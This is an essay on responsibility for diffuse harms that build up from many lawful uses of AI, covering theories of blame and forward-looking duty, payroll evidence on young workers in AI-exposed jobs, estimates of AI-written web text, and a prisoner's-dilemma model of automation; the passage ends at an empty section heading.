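# Responsibility for harms that build up from many ordinary uses of AI

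## What a diffuse harm is, and what it means to be responsible for one

A diffuse harm is one that very many acts produce together, where no single act makes a noticeable or traceable difference. Smog from car exhaust is an example. Some of the harms that people link to artificial intelligence, such as lost jobs and a less reliable web, may also be diffuse, and it is unclear who, if anyone, owes anything because of them.

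Suppose an accounting firm with forty staff hires two graduates most autumns, who spend their first year matching invoices to payments and drafting letters for a senior colleague to correct. This year the partners buy an AI subscription instead, and the existing staff use it to do the same work. Nobody loses a job. The clients get their accounts on time, perhaps a little cheaper, and the two graduates who would have joined never learn that the posts might have existed. But if thousands of other firms make the same choice, many graduates find no first job in accounting, and some years later the profession is short of people who learned the work in junior posts. Whether firms are doing this on such a scale is an empirical question. If they are, what, if anything, did this firm do wrong?

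Three conditions make the graduates' trouble a diffuse harm. Many people or organisations contribute to it. Each contribution is permissible on its own, meaning lawful and acceptable by ordinary moral standards. Nobody can trace the effect to any one contributor, so no unemployed graduate can show that a particular firm is the reason, since another applicant might have got the post anyway. Galvin and Harris (2014) describe a similar structure in car journeys, where the emissions from one trip are too small to make smog or alter the climate, but the emissions from millions of trips are calamitous. They say that the single act causes no harm, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can trace the harm, because an effect can be real but too small, or too mixed up with other effects, for anyone to find.

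The main difference between diffuse harms and the harms AI law usually deals with is that each act contributing to a diffuse harm is permissible. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an April 2026 analysis, Sweden's National Board of Trade argues that European regulators step in mainly when something is illegal or clearly injures an individual. Many effects of AI come instead from lawful design choices about ranking, recommendation and nudging. These effects build up gradually across a population, so officials struggle to tie them to a particular actor or breach. The Board is mostly concerned with competition and market access, but its description fits the accounting firm well enough.

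### Neighbouring kinds of harm

Misuse can involve as many people as a diffuse harm. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced intimate images of people without their consent. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) regard this as sexual harassment on an industrial scale. But each image wronged a particular person, and whoever requested it did something wrong. A malfunction is even easier to distinguish from a diffuse harm. In another of their cases, ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with child murder, and the harm involved one output, one victim and one supplier.

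A biased system may harm thousands of people in the same way. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives the example of facial recognition that leads to discrimination against people of colour. All of that harm comes from a system that somebody built and somebody chose to deploy, so questions about responsibility can start with those people. A single catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered pathogen that someone made with AI's help, happens on a particular date and leaves evidence for investigators to follow. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, think catastrophes get so much more attention than slower harms in large part because they are vivid.

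These boundaries are not sharp. Hacker and colleagues treat a wrong birthday in a chatbot's answer as a local error, but they also think that enough false answers damage a society's shared supply of information. Malfunctions that are each too trivial to complain about can together become a diffuse harm.

Others have already observed that some harms from AI are neither accidents nor misuse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) takes the phrase "structural risks" from Zwetsloot and Dafoe for harms that come about because a technology changes the environment and the incentives around it. Its examples include joblessness and military conflict. The second example shows that the category is wider than diffuse harm. If AI changes the incentives of two governments and they end up in a war that neither intended, there are only two contributors,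 and both are easy to identify.

Li and colleagues use the term "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of exchanges between people and AI. Their opening example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the person may find it harder to consider any other view. They present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system. The accumulation in this example happens within one person's life, and a single company may supply every reply, so in principle that company could review the whole sequence and answer for it. A diffuse harm accumulates across strangers, so nobody has the whole sequence to review.

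The paper's reasons why slow harms escape notice apply to both kinds. There is no event to report. Causes are hard to separate. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be leading the person to use the assistant, or both. And researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before they can measure anything. A four-week randomised study of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues, which the paper discusses, shows how hard it is to separate causes. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the study cannot settle whether heavy use made them worse off. Li and colleagues say that such difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent. They are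 equally firm that a change in people is not a harm until someone has specified what is bad about it, which people often fail to do when they discuss AI's effects on society.

### How diffuse harms build up

Some diffuse harms grow steadily with each contribution. If 10,000 firms each drop two job openings, 20,000 openings disappear, and one more firm doing the same brings the total to 20,002.

Other diffuse harms appear only past a threshold. A college can run its accounting course with thirty students or with twenty-five, but at some lower number it closes the course. The last few students it lost then seem to have caused the closure, although nothing distinguishes them from the students it lost earlier.

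Other harms reinforce themselves. When fewer people answer questions on a public forum, the forum becomes less useful, so more people ask a chatbot instead and even fewer answer on the forum. Li and colleagues make the related point that order and repetition matter, since a claim can gain credibility merely because people keep hearing it, and details that someone shared separately can reveal much more when combined. We would miss these effects if we counted the acts one by one.

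The climate effect of AI's energy use seems to involve all of these at once, judging by Hacker and colleagues' account. Carbon accumulates in the atmosphere and stays there for centuries. Warming past certain tipping points causes permanent changes. And a hotter planet needs more cooling, which takes more energy.

Hacker and colleagues also distinguish aggregation from collective harm. Aggregation is the total effect of many people each being somewhat worse off. Collective harm goes beyond that total because a shared function has broken down, as when people stop trusting sources of information in general, including evidence in court. Smuha uses "collective harm" differently, to mean only the sum of what the members of a group suffer. Smuha calls harm beyond that sum "societal harm", a setback to an interest that everybody shares. The integrity of the courts is one such interest, shared even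 by people who never go to court.

How a harm builds up affects what anyone could owe for it. Where openings disappear two at a time, each firm could in principle pay for its share. Nobody has an obvious share in the closing of the college course. With the forum, the people who left early may have done more damage than those who left late, and stopping further departures may not bring it back.

### Cause, blame, liability and duty

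People who ask who is responsible for the graduates' trouble may mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these meanings using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Calling an actor responsible for an occurrence can mean that the actor caused it, has a role with tasks or duties attached, is legally liable for it, or is morally responsible for it.

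Causing a harm is the least demanding way to be responsible for it. The usual test is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. On that test, the accounting firm did not cause the college to close its course, since the course would have closed anyway. Porter and colleagues suggest a looser test, on which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose the college closes the course once a thousand local firms stop hiring, and five thousand have stopped. Any thousand of them would have been enough, and each firm in such a group is needed to make up the thousand. All five thousand are therefore causes, though the course would still have closed if any one of them had kept hiring. This test is easy to meet, and meeting it leaves open how much the firm mattered and whether it was at fault.

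Blame requires more than contributing to a harm. On the standard view, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The partners might plead that competition left them no choice. Thompson often hears that plea from officials, and replies that they usually mean only that they did not choose the range of options. Not having chosen the range narrows what others can blame them for, but does not excuse them altogether. The larger obstacle is that most philosophical theories also require a person to have done something wrong, as *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility for safety in synthetic biology, points out. If each contribution to a diffuse harm is permissible, it is hard to see how anyone could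 be blamed for contributing.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or repair it. It normally requires proof that the defendant caused the harm, and often that the defendant was at fault. Both are hard to prove when the harm builds up from many ordinary uses of AI.

Blame and liability are backward-looking because they concern something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent some state of affairs from now on, whether or not one is to blame for the present one. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and several co-authors develop this sense in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book discussed at length in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On their account, an agent with a forward-looking obligation ought to see to it that the state of affairs in question comes about. Robert Goodin, whose distinction *The Food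 Warden* adopts, separates responsibilities of this kind, which prescribe outcomes, from duties in a narrow sense, which prescribe actions. "Publish how many trainees you hired this year" would be a duty. "See to it that young people can still learn accounting" would be a responsibility, and whoever holds it has to work out the means. In everyday speech both are called duties, which is fine as long as it is clear whether someone owes a particular act or a result.

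On one view, such a responsibility falls to whoever is best placed to bring about the good result. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this cannot be right even for someone who cares only about consequences, because the agent best placed to secure one good thing may have to give up something more valuable to do it. For example, a ministry that could rescue accounting traineeships might do more good by spending the same money on nursing. Other views base responsibility on a person's role or, as the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued, on taking part in the process that produces an injustice.

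Failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility can also be grounds for blame. *The Food Warden* reports van de Poel's view that wrongdoing may consist either in breaking a duty or in failing to live up to a forward-looking responsibility. If an accountants' association took on the job of keeping a way into the trade open and then did nothing for five years, its members could fairly blame it for that, even if no single firm deserved blame for the shortage of posts.

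### Many hands, and a different gap

Writing about public officials in 1980, Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute in so many ways to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. Van de Poel and colleagues define the problem more precisely as one that exists when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any individual in it.

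Thompson would pursue individual fault much further than most inquiries do. People in large organisations often say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and it is often true. Thompson rejects this excuse because it would also excuse the replacement, and every replacement after that, leaving nobody responsible. Even so, after an oil spill or a banking crisis, the faults that investigators can attribute to particular people tend to look small beside the damage. For what remains, Thompson proposes "prospective design responsibility", which means appointing named, independent and well-informed overseers to monitor the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, they can be held responsible for later harm.

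It is a good proposal for an oil company, but the firms that stopped hiring graduates are not an organisation and have no board to appoint an overseer. Smuha finds the problem of many hands at three levels in AI: among the makers of a system's components, among the people inside an institution that uses the system, and across the whole network of institutions that use it. Smuha thinks it is virtually impossible to identify the problematic cause at the network level, and that there may not be one. Drawing on Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work, Smuha adds that opacity makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot see how the parties' conduct interacts.

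Some philosophers think an unorganised crowd can be responsible for a harm. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* reports the view that people who drive every day are collectively responsible for global warming. *Being implicated* describes three passers-by, unaware of one another, who ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam that any two of them could have lifted but none could have lifted alone. Indignation at all three seems apt. But each passer-by had already behaved badly by walking on, and the accounting firm has done nothing comparable. Van de Poel and colleagues have a category that may help: groups with no common aim whose members can still reasonably be expected to organise to avoid harm. The passers-by could have shouted to each other, and five thousand accounting firms could perhaps act through a professional body, but a billion chatbot users could not organise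 unless a government did it for them.

Others distrust the idea of collective responsibility. The philosopher H. D. Lewis, quoted in the Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, called it "barbarous" in 1948, arguing that only individuals bear moral responsibility. For AI projects, the Institute's teaching material suggests avoiding this dispute by assigning specific tasks to individuals, such as documenting where data came from or assessing risks before release. This works where someone can assign those tasks.

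The problem of many hands differs from the "responsibility gap" that some writers see when a machine acts unpredictably. If a system that learned its behaviour from data does something its designers could not foresee and its operators could not prevent, no human seems to meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control for responsibility. Porter and colleagues describe this difficulty and add many hands as a further difficulty. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* also treats many hands as a separate obstacle in the case of automated cars.

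Responsibility gaps and diffuse harms can occur separately. If a lone inventor's robot injures a neighbour in an unforeseeable way, there is a responsibility gap even though only one person built the robot. The accounting firm's software, by contrast, did exactly what its makers advertised. Making AI perfectly predictable would not help the graduates, and might even make things worse for them, since firms would trust it with more of the work. Better testing and more explainable models may therefore narrow the responsibility gap while doing little about diffuse harm.

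### From the lab to the government

Several parties make choices that can affect whether a trained model leaves a graduate without a job. A *lab* is a company that develops and supplies general-purpose AI models. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own products or operations. The accounting firm is one, and so is the software company that built a lab's model into the firm's bookkeeping package. A *user* is a person who uses an AI system for their own tasks, here the accountant. A *platform*, such as a search engine or a social network, carries and ranks what other people make, and probably matters more for harms to shared information than for jobs. A *government* sets the rules on tax, work and education under which all the others make their choices.

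European law already places different obligations on different companies in this chain. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and the Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They argue that these categories no longer match the businesses. A company whose search engine writes its own answers is both a platform and a deployer, and if it also trained the model, it is a lab as well.

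The list does not include the AI system itself. Porter and colleagues do not hold AI systems morally or legally responsible because, in their view, such systems cannot choose to act otherwise, and no legal system treats them as persons.

The parties also see different parts of what is happening. The accountant sees one set of ledgers, and the partners see two posts they did not fill. A lab may be able to measure how much bookkeeping its customers hand to its models, but it cannot tell how many trainees they would otherwise have hired. Government statisticians can count how many young accountants have jobs without knowing which employers bought what software, or why.

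## What has been measured about jobs and shared information

If thousands of firms have done what the accounting firm did, payroll records should show unusually few beginners in certain occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this pattern in records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

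The data show no sign that AI is putting people out of work across the whole economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure is based on this difference. It puts young workers' employment in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Older workers show no comparable gap.

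The 19% is a gap relative to other occupations, not a fall in employment of that size. For every 1,000 young workers the exposed occupations had in November 2022, they had about 890 in June 2026. If they had grown like the other occupations, they would have had 1,100, and 890 is 19% less than 1,100. So slightly more than half of the gap is an actual fall, and the rest is growth that these occupations missed. The gap also doesn't measure how many young people are out of work. A graduate who gives up on accounting and takes a job in a less exposed occupation is employed, but widens the gap by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the others. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

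The gap is growing. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation, so they do not belong in the same series.)

It also seems to come from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. A wave of dismissals would have produced the opposite. Base pay has hardly changed. The example of the accounting firm would lead us to expect this pattern, which makes the harm harder to see because people a firm never hired do not appear in its records.

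### Measuring exposure to AI

The study's results depend on how Brynjolfsson and his co-authors sort occupations by exposure to AI. Their main measure starts from O*NET, a database that breaks American occupations down into tasks. Other researchers had the AI model GPT-4 rate how far a language model could take over each task. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors combine the ratings for each occupation, rank the occupations and divide them into five groups. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several prominent studies have paired such scores with employment data.

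A score like this is a judgement about tasks and doesn't reflect what any employer has done. A bookkeeper gets the same score whether their firm uses AI all day or has never bought any.

The second measure is closer to actual use. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, publishes an index that matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks and classifies them by whether the person was handing over the task or working on it with the model's help. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues include both kinds of use in one regression, only handing over tasks is associated with falling employment among young workers. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, and the association weakens steadily with age. Among workers over 40, working with the model's help is associated with slightly faster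 employment growth.

This is the paper's most direct evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason for the effects of a general downturn to follow how people use a chatbot. The evidence is still indirect, because the index covers only one lab's customers, and a conversation in which someone hands over a task does not show that an employer cut a job.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper by the same authors, suggests why beginners might suffer most. It distinguishes knowledge that people can write down and teach from knowledge that comes with practice. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations that rely heavily on the first kind, while experienced workers' employment has grown in occupations that rely more on the second. In the accounting firm, a trainee could be taught to match an invoice to a payment,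 but would not yet have had the practice needed to know which client's figures to distrust.

### Other explanations for the gap

Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many ways, and any of those differences might have hurt young workers after 2022.

Interest rates are the easiest alternative explanation to address. They rose steeply in 2022, and some industries cut back more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment growth at ages 22 to 25 is about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but accounting for interest rates barely changes that figure. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

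Remote work is harder to separate from AI because jobs that people can do at home are mostly done on a screen, where AI is useful too. Senior colleagues may also find it harder to train beginners from a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking economies between 2017 and 2025. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that once they separated the two kinds of exposure, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own calculation, their figure fell only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler count new hires, while Brynjolfsson's team counts people on the payroll, using American data that run a year further.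 These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but I don't expect them to explain all of it, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

Adjusting for education changes the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18 points shrink to 9. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, 8 points remain, and the margin of error includes zero. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing what people learn on a degree course, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. The researchers also find a similar divergence in jobs that require no degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

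A general slowdown in hiring could also produce a gap without AI. Employers in the United States have been hiring few people and dismissing few. People usually enter exposed occupations at 22 or later, after college, so a slowdown hits this age group especially hard in those occupations. The authors reply that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than a general slowdown would explain.

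Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject as flawed the claim that AI caused the decline. Theirs is one of several studies to find that more exposed occupations were already following different trends from less exposed ones before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors see such differences in their own data, particularly around the pandemic. But they point out that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so the later decline is more than a return to normal.

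Finally, compared with the American economy, the ADP sample has too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in this sample than in national surveys, with most of the discrepancy in education, health care and public administration. They call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused, which seems right. The gap in these records is real, and AI plausibly caused some of it, but the education result suggests that AI's contribution could be well below 19%.

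### France and Canada

Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall without reducing headcount if fewer people are leaving their jobs, as in the American data.

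The French statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has been falling for about two years while the value of the industry's output has risen. Young people entering the field seem to account for most of the decline in employment, in both France and the United States. Because output has risen, a simple slump in demand is a less likely explanation, at least for that industry.

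Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These expectations are weak evidence about future employment, but they could affect hiring now if firms leave posts empty because they think software will soon do the work.

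*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), is more cautious. It describes how AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also raise demand for labour by making workers more productive. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine the net effect because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

Canadian evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Some of the trends began before the technology was widely available. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether the more recent ones were due to AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or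 trade tensions with the United States.

A Statistics Canada study of November 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Another news report, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This means that something other than AI was reducing hiring, though AI could have added to the decline.

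The Centre for the Study of Living Standards, a research institute in Ottawa, found in *The Weakest Link* that a slower economy explains part of the deterioration in young Canadians' prospects. According to its press release, *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada's Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026), the weakness is greatest among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few people aged 15 to 19 hold the office jobs that score highest for exposure to AI. In Canada, as in the United States, the problem is weak hiring rather than layoffs, so a fall in hiring alone cannot show that AI is the cause.

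### How much of the web AI has written

Researchers who study the web have one advantage over labour economists because they can examine the pages themselves, but they have difficulty telling who or what wrote a page.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to measure AI-generated text on the web. The researchers used 5.1 million pages from 71 web scans by Common Crawl, a public archive, made between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last scan contained text that a language model had written or revised. The estimated share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

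The figure includes pages that a person wrote and a model then revised, so it does not mean that models wrote a quarter of the web by themselves. It excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

Small sites account for most of the increase. Visokay and colleagues rank sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The top group includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, hold about 70% of the pages and produced almost 79% of the increase. A typical site in these groups has at most a few dozen pages in the archive. If the spread of AI text is harming the web, much of that harm comes from many small sites that each contribute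 a little.

Prevalence also varies by language and type of site. It was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English, and it was 29.5% on .com sites compared with about 6% on American government and university sites. An average for the whole web is therefore a poor guide to what a particular person reads, especially since the best-connected sites presumably get far more visitors per page than less-connected ones.

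### Why the estimates differ

AI detectors make two kinds of mistake. They flag some human text, and they miss some machine text. If *p* is the true share of pages with AI text, *s* the proportion of those pages that a detector catches and *f* the proportion of human pages that it flags by mistake, then the share of pages it flags is

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and, rearranging,

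*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

On English pages, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues use catches roughly 72% of fully machine-written text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. If it flags 21 of every 100 pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.21 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 24%. On pages that mix English with another language, the detector wrongly flags 28.5% of human text, so 21 flags per 100 pages there would be no evidence of AI.

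The team estimated the false-alarm rate by running the detector on scans from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, and treating every flag as a mistake. They estimated the miss rate from test collections of text whose origin was known. Their full model combines two detectors and lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. It is weakest outside English, where the main detector catches about 36% of machine-written text and most pages are in languages that the test collections do not cover.

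The Pew Research Center also used pages from Common Crawl to estimate the prevalence of AI text in 2026. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Pew study covered only pages in English and reported the share that a single detector flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. Its figure could therefore differ from theirs even if both teams had used the same scan.

A third study gives a higher figure for an earlier date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The researchers, from Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, sampled sites month by month from August 2022 to May 2025, took the earliest archived copy of each, and ran a commercial detector on its longest paragraph. They kept only English text and did not correct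 the results for the detector's errors, although in their own tests it made none on passages of more than 50 words.

Most of the difference between 35% and 24% probably arises because the first figure counts only new pages and the second counts all pages, including the many in 2025 that dated from before ChatGPT. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues give imply that roughly a fifth of all English pages contained AI text in mid-2025, when the share among new pages was about 35%. The same distinction explains how a study by the company Graphite could find that the AI share of new English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026 while the share of all pages kept climbing. As long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones, each month's additions raise the overall share.

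### From prevalence to harm

None of these percentages measures harm. If the dog walker in Louisville had a chatbot tidy up a page of prices, that page counts as AI text, and its readers may be better off. Dolezal and colleagues themselves mention that people writing in a second language can now take part more fluently. Li and colleagues' earlier point, that a change is not a harm until someone has specified what is bad about it, applies here.

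Dolezal and colleagues took six common complaints about AI text, chose something measurable for each, and checked whether it rose or fell from month to month along with the share of AI text on new sites.

| Complaint | What the team measured | Correlation with AI share | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas are less varied | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More statements are false | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
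| Writing is more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Pages cite fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Pages are padded | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Style is more uniform | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two things were unrelated. Only the first and third complaints have *p*-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

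To compare meaning, a program turned each page into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to pages with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.070 between two AI pages and 0.053 between two pages without AI. The AI figure is about a third higher, but both are small because two random web pages rarely have much in common. The difference in tone was larger, with AI pages scoring more than twice as high for positive sentiment.

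The share of AI text rose over almost the whole period, so anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it, whatever the cause. Comparing AI pages directly with other pages avoids that problem, but the two groups may contain different kinds of site. Companies selling things write cheerfully with or without AI. If they were also quick to adopt it, AI pages would look more cheerful and more alike even if AI had not changed the writing.

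Dolezal and colleagues worry that upbeat, similar text on the web may crowd out dissent, but they did not measure that. The reduced variety of meaning, though modest in my view, is a more serious finding than the cheerful tone, because people who search for different opinions can find them only if they exist.

The study does not confirm a rise in false statements, although most of the American adults the team surveyed believed that AI was exposing them to more errors. It does not rule out a rise either, because the test was small. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, which makes at most 250 articles over nearly three years, or fewer than eight a month if they were evenly spread. A test of that size could easily miss a real increase.

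Dolezal and colleagues suggest that people who think the web is full of machine-made errors may start to discount everything on it, including what is true. That would resemble the collapse of trust that Hacker and colleagues call collective harm. But the survey asked people what they believed about AI text, not whether they had stopped trusting what they read.

### Dividing an effect among contributors

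Even if later research established that AI caused half of the gap in young people's employment, the studies would still not show how much of that half was due to any one lab, deployer or user.

The payroll study measures exposure by occupation. An accounting firm that replaced its trainees with software and a rival that has never used AI both count as employers in an exposed occupation, and the 19% covers them together. Several researchers have tried comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues list difficulties with this approach. Firms that adopt AI differ from those that do not in ways that also affect hiring. Some firms may stop hiring in anticipation of using AI, before they have bought any. Effects also spread between firms. If the accounting firm with the software cuts its prices and wins its rival's clients, the rival may be the one that stops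 taking trainees, even though it has never used AI.

Usage data from a lab would not solve this. If one lab's models handled 30% of all the bookkeeping that firms gave to AI, the lab would not necessarily have caused 30% of the missing traineeships. Without AI, existing staff would have done some of that work as overtime, and some of it nobody would have done. Most of the customers could also have bought a similar model from another lab.

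The publisher of a web page is easy to find because every page has an address, but the detectors in these studies estimate only whether AI was involved. They do not identify the lab whose model produced the text, or show what the publisher would have written without AI. They are also much safer to use for estimating a total than as evidence against a person. In October 2026 the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, report no conclusive finding either way.

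Even a perfect detector would not solve the main difficulty, which is that variety is a property of a whole collection of pages. An average scan of the web contains about 1.6 billion pages long enough to study, so if the dog walker took down the page of prices, the average similarity between pages would not noticeably change.

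## How reasonable choices can add up to a bad result

The accounting firm had a good reason to buy software instead of hiring two graduates, since the software cost less. Thousands of firms could each act for an equally good reason and together produce a result that none of them wanted. Economists explain such cases with the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and is not reflected in the price of the activity that causes it. For example, a factory imposes an externality when its smoke blackens a neighbour's washing, because it pays for its coal but not for the damage.

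*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that automation can impose a cost of this kind on other businesses. A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps everything it saves on wages, but the staff then have less to spend, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms.

### Five firms that share a market

The model has a number of identical firms that sell the same product. Either a person or AI can do each job, and each firm chooses what share of its jobs to automate. The choice depends on four quantities:

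- *s* is the saving per automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *l* is the spending that the whole sector loses per automated task. It equals the wage, times the share of wages that workers spend on the sector's product, times the share of lost income that no new job or benefit replaces.
- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* is the integration friction. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and *k* measures how fast the cost of handing over the next task rises.

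Suppose a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks and considers one more. It would save *s* and pay *ka* to integrate the task. It would also lose some sales, but since the firms split the market equally, only *l*/*N* of the lost spending comes out of its own revenue. It goes on automating until the saving no longer exceeds these two costs:

*s* = *ka* + *l*/*N*, so *a* = (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*.

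If all the firms moved together, each would also bear its part of the sales that the others' automation destroyed, and those parts add up to the full *l*. Their joint profit is therefore highest where

*s* = *ka* + *l*, so *a* = (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

The gap between the two shares is *l*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. A monopolist would have no gap, because all the lost sales would be its own. The gap widens as the number of firms grows, so in this model more competition makes the problem worse.

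Suppose five firms have 100 jobs each. The wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, and *k* is 1. Workers spend half their wages in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost income. The saving per automated task, *s*, is then 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, and the sector's lost spending per automated task, *l*, is 1 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.35/5, or 63% of its tasks. Their joint profit would be highest if each automated 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%.

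The table shows how one firm's profit changes from its level before AI, measured in wages.

| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| This firm automates 63% | +10.0 | +2.2 |

The firm earns more by automating 63%, whatever the others do. But when all five do so, each gains 2.2 when it could have gained 6.1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Workers lose too, since their total income falls to 56% of its earlier level, compared with 76% if the firms had stopped at the joint optimum. Every firm in the model knows exactly how automation affects sales, so none of them is automating by mistake. A firm that held back alone would end up worse off than before AI existed.

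### The tax, and why other remedies fall short

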